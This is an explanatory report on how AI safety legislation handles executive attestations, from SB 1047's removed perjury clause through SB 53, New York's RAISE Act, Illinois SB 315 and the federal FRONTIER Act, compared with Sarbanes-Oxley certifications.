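Statements under penalty of perjury are routine in California. Most residents must file a state income tax return, which includes one. Public officials sign them on annual financial disclosures, drivers on licence applications, and some businesses on compliance filings under newer privacy rules. Wiener was right to present the officer's certification as a familiar kind of document, although few of the others require a judgement about catastrophic risk.

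Prosecutions are much rarer, but they do happen over ordinary paperwork. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Flores* (1995), a jury had convicted a man of perjury in an application for a duplicate driver's licence. In the Ninth Circuit's *Rivera v. Lynch* (2016), a man had pleaded no contest to a similar charge and received 180 days in county jail.

Good statewide figures are scarce. Brookings described perjury as rarely charged and even more rarely proved, because intent is hard to show, but gave no numbers. As a rough comparison, the Texas Legislative Budget Board counted 27 arrests for aggravated perjury in the 2018 fiscal year, and fewer than ten people entered state prison for it. That offence mainly concerns official proceedings, so the count leaves out many false statements on forms.

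*Block SB 1047*, a critical article in From the New World, quotes the state Senate's Appropriations Committee as expecting the bill's expansion of perjury to cost counties "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in incarceration. The figure was probably a standard allowance for a new crime rather than a forecast that several executives would go to jail, since the bill would have applied to only a few companies, each with one signing officer.

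A low overall rate of prosecution would have given an executive little reassurance, because few people look into a false licence application, but investigators would have read a developer's certification line by line after a cyberattack that caused $500 million of damage. Brookings acknowledged warnings that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause against developers. California's district attorneys, who bring most criminal cases, are elected. An honest officer would have had a good defence, but she might have had to hand over her emails, and her staff might have had to testify, before a jury accepted it.

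## Why was perjury removed, and what penalty was left?

Wiener removed perjury from SB 1047 in August 2024, after start-up investors and an AI developer objected to it. He said civil penalties would replace it, but the same amendments limited those penalties to violations that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. If an officer had signed a false statement that did neither, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the company to remedy the violation, but could not have sought a penalty under the bill from the company or the officer.

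### What Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz asked for

Y Combinator and the Chamber of Progress had complained publicly about the threat of prison. Two other companies sent lawmakers detailed letters that summer, which differed greatly in how much they emphasized perjury.

On 23 July, the AI developer Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which was due to consider the bill next. Anthropic did not support the bill as written but promised to if the Legislature made all the changes it listed. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a developer for large penalties if its safety protocol fell short of the bill's standards, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a similar policy and still found many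 ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, let developers decide what their protocols contained, and make them share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

Much later in the letter, Anthropic asked the Legislature to remove "mentions of criminal penalties or legal terms like 'perjury'", which it considered inessential to the bill's main aims. The request was in a list of "minor changes" that also included a longer deadline for reporting safety incidents. Anthropic did not argue that honest executives would go to jail or mention the officer's signature. It may have wanted to drop the officer's filing altogether, since it proposed that developers publish their protocols instead of sending them "and various other documents" to the Division.

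However, Anthropic would have kept enforcement before harm occurred for cases where a developer failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, where it made materially false statements about one, or where there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to the public.

Andreessen Horowitz made the perjury clause one of its main objections in its letter of 2 August. Besides its legal argument about omitted risks, the firm argued that it would help the biggest companies, because large software companies had "armies of lawyers" to deal with certifications while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. The firm urged Wiener to "seriously reconsider this provision".

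The argument about cost was weak, because a company that could spend more than $100 million on computing power could presumably pay a lawyer to review a few filings. The July draft also covered companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. At 10^18 operations per dollar, those companies would have spent at least $30 million.

### What Wiener announced on 15 August

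The Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments on 15 August. According to a press release from Wiener, the amendments would replace the criminal penalties for perjury with civil penalties, leaving no criminal penalties in the bill. He said this change was made because opponents had misrepresented the provision and because a civil penalty was a good enough deterrent against lying to the government.

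Wiener had defended the clause in his letter six weeks earlier, and he did not concede that it had put honest officers at risk. He seems to have decided that it was no longer worth the argument, because critics could simply say that engineers would go to jail, and answering them required explaining the law of perjury.

Some press coverage credited Anthropic with the change. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) listed the end of the perjury threat among the results of the company's input. It also quoted Wiener, who said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, though not everything the company asked for. Anthropic did ask for the change in a letter, but it was a minor request, and Andreessen Horowitz pressed the same point harder ten days later. Anthropic probably had more influence because it offered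 its support in return. Neither letter shows what persuaded Wiener.

His description of civil penalties as replacing criminal ones was misleading, because the bill already had both before August. The California Legislature's July draft let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty for any violation from 2026 onwards, including a false certification. The August amendments removed the criminal penalty and narrowed the civil one. Tech Policy Press's bill tracker listed both changes, with civil penalties replacing criminal ones and the Attorney General losing some of the power to seek civil penalties.

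Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, described the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The compliance statements would "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents" to public agencies, he wrote, and he did not suggest that a new civil penalty would deter false statements.

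### A false statement that harmed nobody

Under Section 22606(a)(1) of the final text, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The harm could be far smaller than the $500 million that the bill used to define a critical harm.

A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and a later violation up to 30 percent. The July draft used the same percentages. The table compares how the two versions treat a knowingly false filing that caused no harm and no imminent threat.

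| Possible consequence | July draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury charge against the officer | Yes | No |
| Civil penalty against the developer | Up to 10% of computing cost, 30% if repeated | None |
| Injunction against the developer | No | Yes |
| Damages | Only if someone suffered a loss | Only if someone suffered a loss |
| Penalty for an auditor who lied in an audit report | None | Yes |

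Ines Duarte, the invented Calder Systems officer, certified compliance a week after learning that her staff had skipped a required test. If Calder had spent $200 million on computing power to train the model, and an employee had reported Duarte to the Attorney General before anything went wrong, the July draft would have exposed her to up to four years in custody and Calder to a penalty of up to $20 million. Under the final text, neither would have faced these punishments.

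The Attorney General might have argued that a false statement about an untested model was itself a threat to public safety. That argument would have been plausible if the missing test later showed that the model could help someone attack a power grid, but it would have failed if Calder ran the test and the model passed.

Even if harm had followed, it would have been hard to blame on the statement. If an attacker had used the model to destroy $3 million of equipment at a water plant, Calder's failure to test or its decision to release the model might have caused the damage. Duarte's statement would have caused it only if the Attorney General would have stepped in on learning the truth. The state would probably have sought its penalty for the failure to test and used the statement as evidence that Calder knew about that failure.

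The California Legislature also never wrote an explicit ban on false statements into the officer's clause. The Attorney General would have had to argue that a false statement of compliance did not count as one, or that the developer had not provided the assessments and descriptions the clause required. A court would probably have agreed, since the duty would otherwise have been pointless, but Calder's lawyers could have contested it. Another section prohibited false or materially misleading statements about a safety protocol, but only those that broke some other state law.

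### Injunctions, damages and other state laws

The Attorney General's best remedy against Calder would have been an injunction. Under the July draft, a court could grant one only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The August amendments made injunctions easier to get by removing that condition, but they also made penalties harder to impose.

A judge could have ordered Calder to run the missing test, file a corrected statement and suspend access to the model until it had done both. A suspension might have hurt Calder more than a penalty. If the model brought in $2 million a day, a ten-day suspension would have cost the company as much as the largest first penalty in the July draft.

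Lawyers could have disagreed about how readily a court would grant such an order. Calvin described the bar as "high but reachable", because California courts generally grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. But the final text did not include that condition, and Anthropic worried in August that the Attorney General could use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred. Skipping a test for cyberattack capabilities might have met Calvin's standard, but falsely claiming that Duarte had read a report probably would not have.

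An injunction is also a poor deterrent to lying, because it mainly governs future conduct. If Calder had run the test as soon as the Attorney General called, and the model had passed, a judge would have had little left to order. A developer that expected this could have skipped the test, signed the statement and waited to see whether anyone noticed.

The other remedies in the bill would have added little. A court could have declared that Calder had broken the law and ordered it to pay the state's legal fees. Damages would not have been available, because nobody had suffered a loss. The bill also allowed punitive damages under section 3294 of the Civil Code, but that section allows them only in addition to actual damages. A court could also grant "any other relief" it thought appropriate, but a judge would probably not have used those words to impose a penalty that the Legislature had restricted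 a few lines earlier.

Calvin relied on other state laws, which the bill left in force, but he did not name one. The most likely candidate is section 115 of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false or forged "instrument" for filing in a public office. If it had applied to the officer's statement, Duarte could still have gone to jail, and removing perjury would have changed less than either side thought. But prosecutors typically use the section against people who file forged deeds and similar records. Courts have extended it to some other documents without settling its limits, so a prosecutor could not have been sure that it covered the statement.

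California's unfair competition law would have been easier to use. It lets the Attorney General seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice, without proving that anyone was harmed. A single false statement might therefore have cost Calder $2,500, a small sum for a company that had spent $200 million on one model.

California lawmakers still use the threat of perjury charges to discourage false filings. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Lawsuits, liens, and other encumbrances* (2026) analyses a bill that would increase the penalties for fraudulent liens, partly by adding attestations under penalty of perjury.

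Duarte might have worried more about publicity than about any of these laws. The bill protected employees who reported violations, and it let the Attorney General publish their complaints if that served the public interest. Calder would also have had to publish its audit report, including any violations the auditor found. It could have redacted trade secrets and similar information, but it couldn't have removed a finding merely because it was embarrassing.

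### Why an auditor could be fined

The August amendments created a penalty for lying even when the lie caused no harm, but it applied to outside auditors. The final text prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report. It also let the Attorney General seek fines from auditors who broke the audit rules intentionally or with reckless disregard, whether or not anyone was hurt.

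Suppose Calder's auditor had also known about the skipped test and had written that staff ran it. The auditor could have been fined, but Duarte could not have been fined for telling the Attorney General the same lie. An auditor would also have risked a fine for recklessness, such as signing without opening the test reports, but an officer would not.

The fines were small compared with the developer's penalties. The limit was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. The provision was badly drafted, because it applied the $50,000 limit only to violations of section 22604, which covered operators of large computing clusters, and gave no separate figure for an auditor's first violation.

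The same provision appears to contain a wrong cross-reference. Section 22606(a)(3) makes auditors liable for violating paragraph (6) of section 22603(e), without mentioning intent or recklessness. But paragraph (6) requires the developer to publish the audit report and give the Attorney General access to it, and places no duty on the auditor. The drafters almost certainly meant paragraph (7), which bans misrepresentations. Calvin's summary supports this reading, since it lists penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresent something in a report.

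A dishonest auditor would probably still have been liable despite the mistake. The provision also covered intentional or reckless violations of every other paragraph of section 22603(e), including paragraph (7), and a knowing misrepresentation is intentional.

It is harder to explain why the Legislature didn't treat officers the same way. Anthropic had argued that if the state could enforce the law before harm occurred, it might punish developers for reasonable choices in a young field. That is a good reason not to fine a company over the design of its tests, but it does not apply to a company that lies about whether it ran them. Anthropic had recognised this difference when it proposed keeping enforcement against materially false statements. The final text kept only one of Anthropic's three exceptions, imminent danger, as a ground for penalties before harm, so developers got more on this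 point than Anthropic had requested.

### The opponents and the veto

Anthropic was the only major opponent that clearly changed its position. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It called the new version "halfway" between its own proposal and the original bill. The letter did not mention perjury or the officer's statement. Anthropic counted honesty among the bill's main benefits, because nothing at the time stopped companies from making misleading statements about their protocols or test results. It did not point out that the new text had removed the penalty for such statements when no harm followed.

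Most of the other opponents still opposed the bill after it was amended. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments in a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Crouse reported at the end of August that eight members of Congress from California opposed it, partly because they thought it was too early for standardised safety tests. Andreessen Horowitz kept criticising the bill loudly even though Wiener had dropped the clause it had asked him to reconsider. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

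The threat of prison had made a memorable slogan, but removing the words "under penalty of perjury" did not address these opponents' other objections. They thought the bill would slow innovation, or that California was regulating a technology that nobody yet knew how to test.

Newsom did not mention the officer's statement, perjury or the duties of executives in his veto message of 29 September. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security". These objections would have applied equally to the July draft, so the veto does not show what he thought about making an executive sign. He wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear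 and enforceable", but did not propose any or comment on those in the bill.

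## Do the later frontier AI laws require an executive's signature?

None of the four main measures that followed SB 1047 seems to require an executive to sign a statement about compliance. California's SB 53 of 2025, Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, have no such clause. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers rewrote in March 2026, appears to have none either. All four penalise the company for false statements even if nobody gets hurt, which SB 1047's final text did not do. SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act require an outside auditor's signature.

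### Three state laws and a federal bill

Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener wrote, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed Wiener's SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its written plan for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and any other steps it took under the framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

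Nobody has to sign any of these documents. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the company doesn't have to name an executive responsible for it.

New York came closer to naming a responsible person. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025, it required a safety protocol that designated senior personnel responsible for oversight, according to JD Supra. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Hochul objected that the act would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

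Lawmakers probably dropped the requirement to designate senior personnel in the rewriting, because California's law has no equivalent, and they are unlikely to have added a requirement for an officer's signature at the same time. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists ten sections on subjects such as transparency, reporting and violations, and none of the headings mentions certification or attestation.

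Illinois's frontier AI law passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats much of the text of California's law but adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

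From 2027, a large frontier developer in Illinois must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The statement lists the company's main owners and three contacts. The first contact only has to receive the government's inquiries, so a company could name a junior lawyer. New York requires a similar statement every two years (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

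Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The bill combines published frameworks, annual audits and a disclosure statement like the one in Illinois. Unlike the states, it defines a large frontier developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would have further duties.

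The table compares the measures, using the federal bill as introduced.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Nobody | Apparently nobody | Lead auditor | Lead auditor; for very large developers, also an official of an outside verifier |
| Whom the developer must name | Nobody | Contacts | Main owners and three contacts | Main owners and three contacts; very large developers also name the verifier's official |
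| False statements that can bring a penalty | Material ones about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework | False statements, probably on California's terms | Same as California | Inaccurate statements and false impressions in transparency reports; material misrepresentations in very large developers' reports to the government |
| State of mind | Knowledge not necessary; good-faith exception | Probably same as California | Same as California | "Knowingly" for transparency reports, with a good-faith exception; neither for reports to the government |
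| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

### Penalties for false statements without harm

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Both bans apply wherever the statement appears, so a company could break the law in a blog post, or perhaps through something its chief executive says in an interview. SB 1047's clause, by contrast, concerned the contents of an occasional filing.

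The ban also covers some honest statements. A signer who believed what she signed could not have committed perjury, however careless she had been. SB 53 exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". Paul Renner, the invented officer who signed without checking because he assumed that his staff had, would probably have escaped a perjury charge. Under SB 53, his company could face a penalty for repeating the same assumption in public if a court found it unreasonable. The law does not specify whether the company must prove that it acted reasonably or the Attorney General must prove that it did not.

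California lawmakers narrowed their ban on false statements before passing it. According to the California Assembly, amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An early New York State Senate print of RAISE had a narrower ban, covering only statements that the developer knew were false or materially misleading, but it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the enacted law's limits for false statements as $1 million and $3 million.

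A penalty of $1 million is small for a large frontier developer. The law applies that label only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The law would deter lying mainly if the company feared the publicity of a lawsuit or expected the Attorney General to count several violations.

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to large developers. Illinois copied this mismatch. California's Attorney General might still be able to sue a smaller developer under the state's unfair competition law, though only for a small sum.

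The FRONTIER Act's general ban is narrower than California's because it covers only transparency reports and only statements that the developer knew were inaccurate. But those statements would not have to be material, and the bill also bans conveying "a false impression", so a report could break the rule by arranging true statements misleadingly. The penalty would apply to frontier developers of every size.

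The federal bill also has a good-faith exception, worded almost the same as California's. The exception seems to add little, because a company that knows a statement is inaccurate can rarely make it in good faith. A court might still use the exception to excuse a deliberate simplification, such as a rounded test score.

Very large developers would have to send the government a report after each outside assessment, and could pay a penalty for any material misrepresentation or omission in it, even if they didn't know about the error and acted in good faith. An honest mistake in this report could therefore cost more than the same mistake in a report to the public.

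### A test that nobody ran

Calder Systems, the hypothetical developer whose officer certified compliance after staff skipped a test, would have paid no penalty under SB 1047's final text if its model harmed nobody. Calder's legal position would be different under the later measures.

Suppose it is 2028, all four measures are in force, and the federal bill has not displaced the state laws. Calder has annual revenue of $2 billion, and its framework requires a cyberattack test before each release. On 1 March, it releases a new model and publishes a transparency report stating that staff ran the test. They did not, and Ines Duarte, the chief technology officer, knows this from an email. Ninety days later, an employee tells the authorities. Calder runs the test, and the model passes.

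In California, Calder could owe up to $1 million for the false statement. Skipping the test is another violation, because the law also penalises large frontier developers that don't follow their own frameworks, so the maximum is at least $2 million. The Attorney General would not have to show any harm or danger. But the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and a court might impose a much smaller one once the model had passed.

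In New York, the false statement alone could cost up to $1 million. Illinois would penalise the same two failures as California, and if a court treated one of them as a "subsequent violation", the maximum penalty for it would be $3 million. The Illinois audit might also expose the missing test before any employee reported it. The auditor must describe material deviations from the law's requirements, and Calder would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

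The federal penalty could be much larger because the bill counts each day of a continuing violation separately, at up to $1 million a day. If Calder left the false report online for ninety days, the Attorney General could ask for up to $90 million. The federal maximum would exceed the $20 million that Calder risked under SB 1047's July draft within three weeks. Calder would answer that it made the statement only once, on 1 March. A court might accept that argument, but Calder would also have to explain why it went ninety days without following its framework.

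Duarte would pay nothing under any of the four, but federal criminal law might still apply to her. Section 1001 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. Publishing a false report on Calder's website would not necessarily violate Section 1001. But if Calder redacted anything in its transparency report, the FRONTIER Act would require it to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. If Duarte had someone send that copy, knowing it was false, prosecutors could consider charging her, whether or not she had signed it.

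The outcome would change if Duarte hadn't known about the missing test. If faulty software had recorded the test as complete and staff had checked the record before writing the report, the good-faith exception would probably protect the statement. It would not excuse the missing test, because in California and Illinois the exception applies only to statements. Calder could still face a penalty for failing to follow its framework, though presumably a small one.

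Now suppose an employee had copied the sentence from the previous model's report and nobody had checked it. California and Illinois could penalise the statement because it was unreasonable. The federal ban would not apply because nobody knew the sentence was false. Calder would still have broken its federal duty to follow its framework.

The outcome is less clear if the employee who wrote the sentence believed it, while Duarte knew the truth but never read the report. American courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, but they disagree about whether a company lies "knowingly" when one employee makes the statement and another knows that it is wrong. That disagreement would give a company that wants to stay within the federal ban an incentive to keep bad news from the people who write its reports. SB 1047's clause would mostly have avoided the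 problem of divided knowledge by making one named officer vouch for the statement.

California's SB 53 is the only one of the four laws already in force. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated it with a model release. An outside allegation has little legal effect by itself, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Developers also write their own frameworks, so a dispute over compliance can become one over what the company meant. A signed statement would at least have put the company's interpretation on record before anyone challenged it.

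### The auditor's signature

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings. The lead auditor signs the report to certify its results.

The auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the requirements. SB 1047 and the early print of RAISE had similar audit clauses. SB 1047 required both an officer's statement and an auditor's report, but the drafters of the Illinois and federal measures kept only the auditor's report.

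Neither measure requires the developer to designate senior personnel. If Calder put nobody in charge of safety, its auditor would have to report the weakness, but the Attorney General probably couldn't seek a penalty for it unless Calder's framework had promised to appoint someone. The audit therefore pressures a company to make an executive responsible, but that executive makes no statement to the state.

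Auditors in Illinois also face less legal risk than they would have under SB 1047, which would have fined them for knowing misrepresentations. The Illinois act penalizes only large frontier developers. An auditor who signed a false report might face a fraud claim or lose clients, but would face no penalty under the act. The federal bill likewise provides no penalty for a false report by the annual auditor.

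For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act adds a second outsider, an "independent verification organization" with a licence from the Commerce Department. The annual auditor determines whether the developer followed its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It must report at least every six months, and its lead partner or an equivalent official must certify that:

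- the report is accurate and omits no material information;
- the organisation was qualified to do the assessment;
- it has no conflicts of interest;
- the assessment complied with the regulations.

This certification is the closest thing in the bill to the attestation that SB 1047's drafts required. The official certifies accuracy without a qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge", and the report goes directly to a federal agency, so section 1001 would cover a lie.

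The official would also have to sign a judgement about risk. Within 14 days of receiving an assessment report, the developer must tell the verifier how it will fix any problems. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is at least as hard to judge as the questions the officer would have had to answer under SB 1047, and the official would know the company less well.

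The Commerce Department would have to revoke the verifier's licence if a model it verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The verifier would also lose its licence if it knowingly misrepresented something in a report, though the bill sets no fine for this. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused it.

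The developer must give the government the name, email address and telephone number of the verifier's lead partner, but it doesn't have to name the executive who approved its own response.

Auditors and verifiers depend heavily on what the developer's staff tell them, and neither measure requires the staff to sign anything. Ordinary auditing practice may partly make up for this in Illinois, which requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American auditors normally ask a client's managers to sign a letter confirming that they have provided complete and accurate information. If auditors of frontier developers do the same, Duarte might end up signing a private version of the statement that SB 1047 would have required developers to send to the Attorney General.

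A false letter would probably break the Illinois ban on false statements, because the ban is not limited to public statements. Calder, not Duarte, would pay the penalty. But the letter would show investigators what she had claimed to know, as a signed filing would have.

### Other ways the measures reach executives

The FRONTIER Act includes a prison sentence for disobeying an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violated the order, or wilfully directed someone else to, could receive up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum prison sentence is longer than California's for perjury, and it could apply to an executive who told staff to keep a suspended model running.

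A penalty for disobeying an emergency order would be easier to defend in court than the perjury clause was, because the order would tell the company what it must stop doing. But the penalty would apply only after the government had found an emergency, so it would not make routine safety reports more honest.

The California and Illinois laws rely on employees to bring problems to executives' attention. A large frontier developer must let employees who work on safety incidents report serious dangers or violations anonymously within the company. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. If a colleague of Duarte's had reported the skipped test, she would have had trouble claiming later that nobody told her. These laws make it harder for her to avoid information that someone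 else wants her to have, though they don't require her to describe her checks, as SB 1047 would have.

Company chiefs signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. A chief executive who later failed to keep it would have broken a promise, but not made a false statement of fact. A company could make such a promise enforceable in California by writing it into its frontier AI framework, because SB 53 penalises large frontier developers that do not follow their frameworks.

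### How a signature could return

Regulators may be able to require an officer's signature without a new law. New York's disclosure statement must follow a form that a new office within the Department of Financial Services prescribes, and must include whatever information the office requires. The office can also write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The department already requires executives at banks and insurers to sign yearly cybersecurity filings.

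A signature line on the disclosure form would achieve little by itself, because the form mainly identifies the company and its owners. The office would also have to ask about safety compliance, and developers might sue on the ground that this exceeded its powers. The penalty for false information is also light. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives it as $1,000 for each day the company fails to correct the information, which would do little to deter a dishonest company until it was caught.

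Illinois gives its emergency management agency a similar power over the disclosure form, with the same daily penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could set the format of developers' reports and require additional information in the report that follows an outside assessment. An officer's statement would fit more naturally in that report than in a disclosure form, because the report already deals with safety and a material misrepresentation in it could cost the company $1 million a day.

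The federal bill would also make it much harder for states to require a signature, because it would stop them from adopting or enforcing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of laws the provision targets. States could keep general laws that do not single out AI developers, so California could still prosecute perjury. But it probably couldn't make a developer's chief technology officer file a statement of compliance about catastrophic risk, with or without the penalty of perjury.

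## Has making executives sign company accounts made the accounts more honest?

Making executives sign company accounts has probably made the accounts somewhat more honest, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from the signatures. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every US public company to sign for its accounts, and researchers have studied this more closely than any other attestation by executives. Some companies that had been reporting aggressively reported more conservatively afterwards, but the Act changed auditing and corporate governance at the same time. Prosecutors have rarely charged anyone with false certification, and the jury in the best-known trial acquitted the defendant.

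### Two certifications for one report

Congress passed the Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. Section 302 is the civil requirement, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces. Under the text in the U.S. Code, both officers must certify in each annual and quarterly report that:

- they have reviewed the report;
- based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue or misleading statement on a material matter, and its figures fairly present the company's finances;
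- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, and have evaluated them within the past 90 days;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.

Internal controls are procedures that keep accounts accurate, such as having a second person approve large payments. Congress made ignorance a weaker excuse by requiring officers to vouch for these controls. A chief executive who is told nothing could truthfully certify that he knows of no errors, but he must also certify that he set up a system for being told. SB 1047 would have required the officer to describe her checks, but it would not have required such a system.

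The SEC put section 302 into effect on 29 August 2002. Ropes & Gray (2002) explained to clients that the SEC's rules also made companies maintain and evaluate "disclosure controls", which cover all the information a company must report, including non-financial information.

Section 906 is the criminal requirement. Both officers must certify that the report "fully complies" with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. The U.S. Code sets a maximum of 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine for an officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

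The statute does not specify how "willfully" differs from "knowing". In federal criminal law, "willfully" usually means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Suppose staff at Tarrant Mills, an invented food company, recorded $40 million of January's sales in December to meet a profit target. If the finance chief knew this and signed the annual certification anyway, she could receive up to 10 years in prison. To seek 20, prosecutors would probably also have to show that she knew she was breaking the law. If she had believed the figures, she would not have committed a crime under section 906, just as an honest officer would not have committed perjury under SB 1047.

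Section 906 sets no express penalty for refusing to sign (Business Crimes Bulletin, 2002). The Justice Department thought it could prosecute executives who refused under existing criminal law, according to a letter that Biden placed in the Senate's record (*Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, 2003).

### The signatures underneath

A chief executive cannot check every sale, so many companies first have managers sign for their own part of the accounts, which lawyers call sub-certification. The practice began almost as soon as executives had to sign. In August 2002, the Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results* described executives who were making subordinates certify divisional results for the first time.

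A year later, the Association for Financial Professionals surveyed 555 corporate treasury and finance officials. More than two-thirds had to certify information they provided, according to IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003). PLANSPONSOR's *Companies Asking Financial Professionals to 'Subcertify' Financial Data* reported that some signed for particular account balances and others for broader matters, including the adequacy of their department's controls and compliance with the company's code of conduct.

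Sub-certification is now routine. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports that 92 percent of 102 companies surveyed in late 2025 used it every quarter, and one in four of them had at least 51 people signing. In an earlier survey by the Society for Corporate Governance (2018), 19 percent reported 50 or more signers.

Neither the Act nor the SEC's rules require any of this. *One More Anniversary* (Lynn, 2022) explains its legal value to top executives. To convict a chief executive of wilful false certification, prosecutors must prove that he knew the report was wrong, which is harder if his managers had told him in writing that it was right. Specific assurances protect him more than vague ones.

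Specific assurances are also more likely to expose a problem. If the head of frozen foods at Tarrant Mills signs a form saying her division's accounts are accurate, she may not think about the January sales. If the form asks whether her division recorded any sale before the goods left the warehouse, she has to disclose the problem or lie about it. Section 302 does not apply to her, as *SOX302 Certifications* (Zito 2020) notes, but she might lose her job or face a fraud charge if she lies.

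A practitioner told Compliance Week that companies too often demand sub-certifications from employees who lack the responsibility or expertise to make them. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warned that when so many people sign, nobody may know who is ultimately responsible.

Many of the companies that EY surveyed said sub-certification had seldom or never identified a concern. Managers may be correcting errors before they sign, or signing without much thought, and the survey doesn't show which. About 79 percent of the companies sent out the forms after the reporting period had ended, when a manager could still report a misdated sale but not prevent it.

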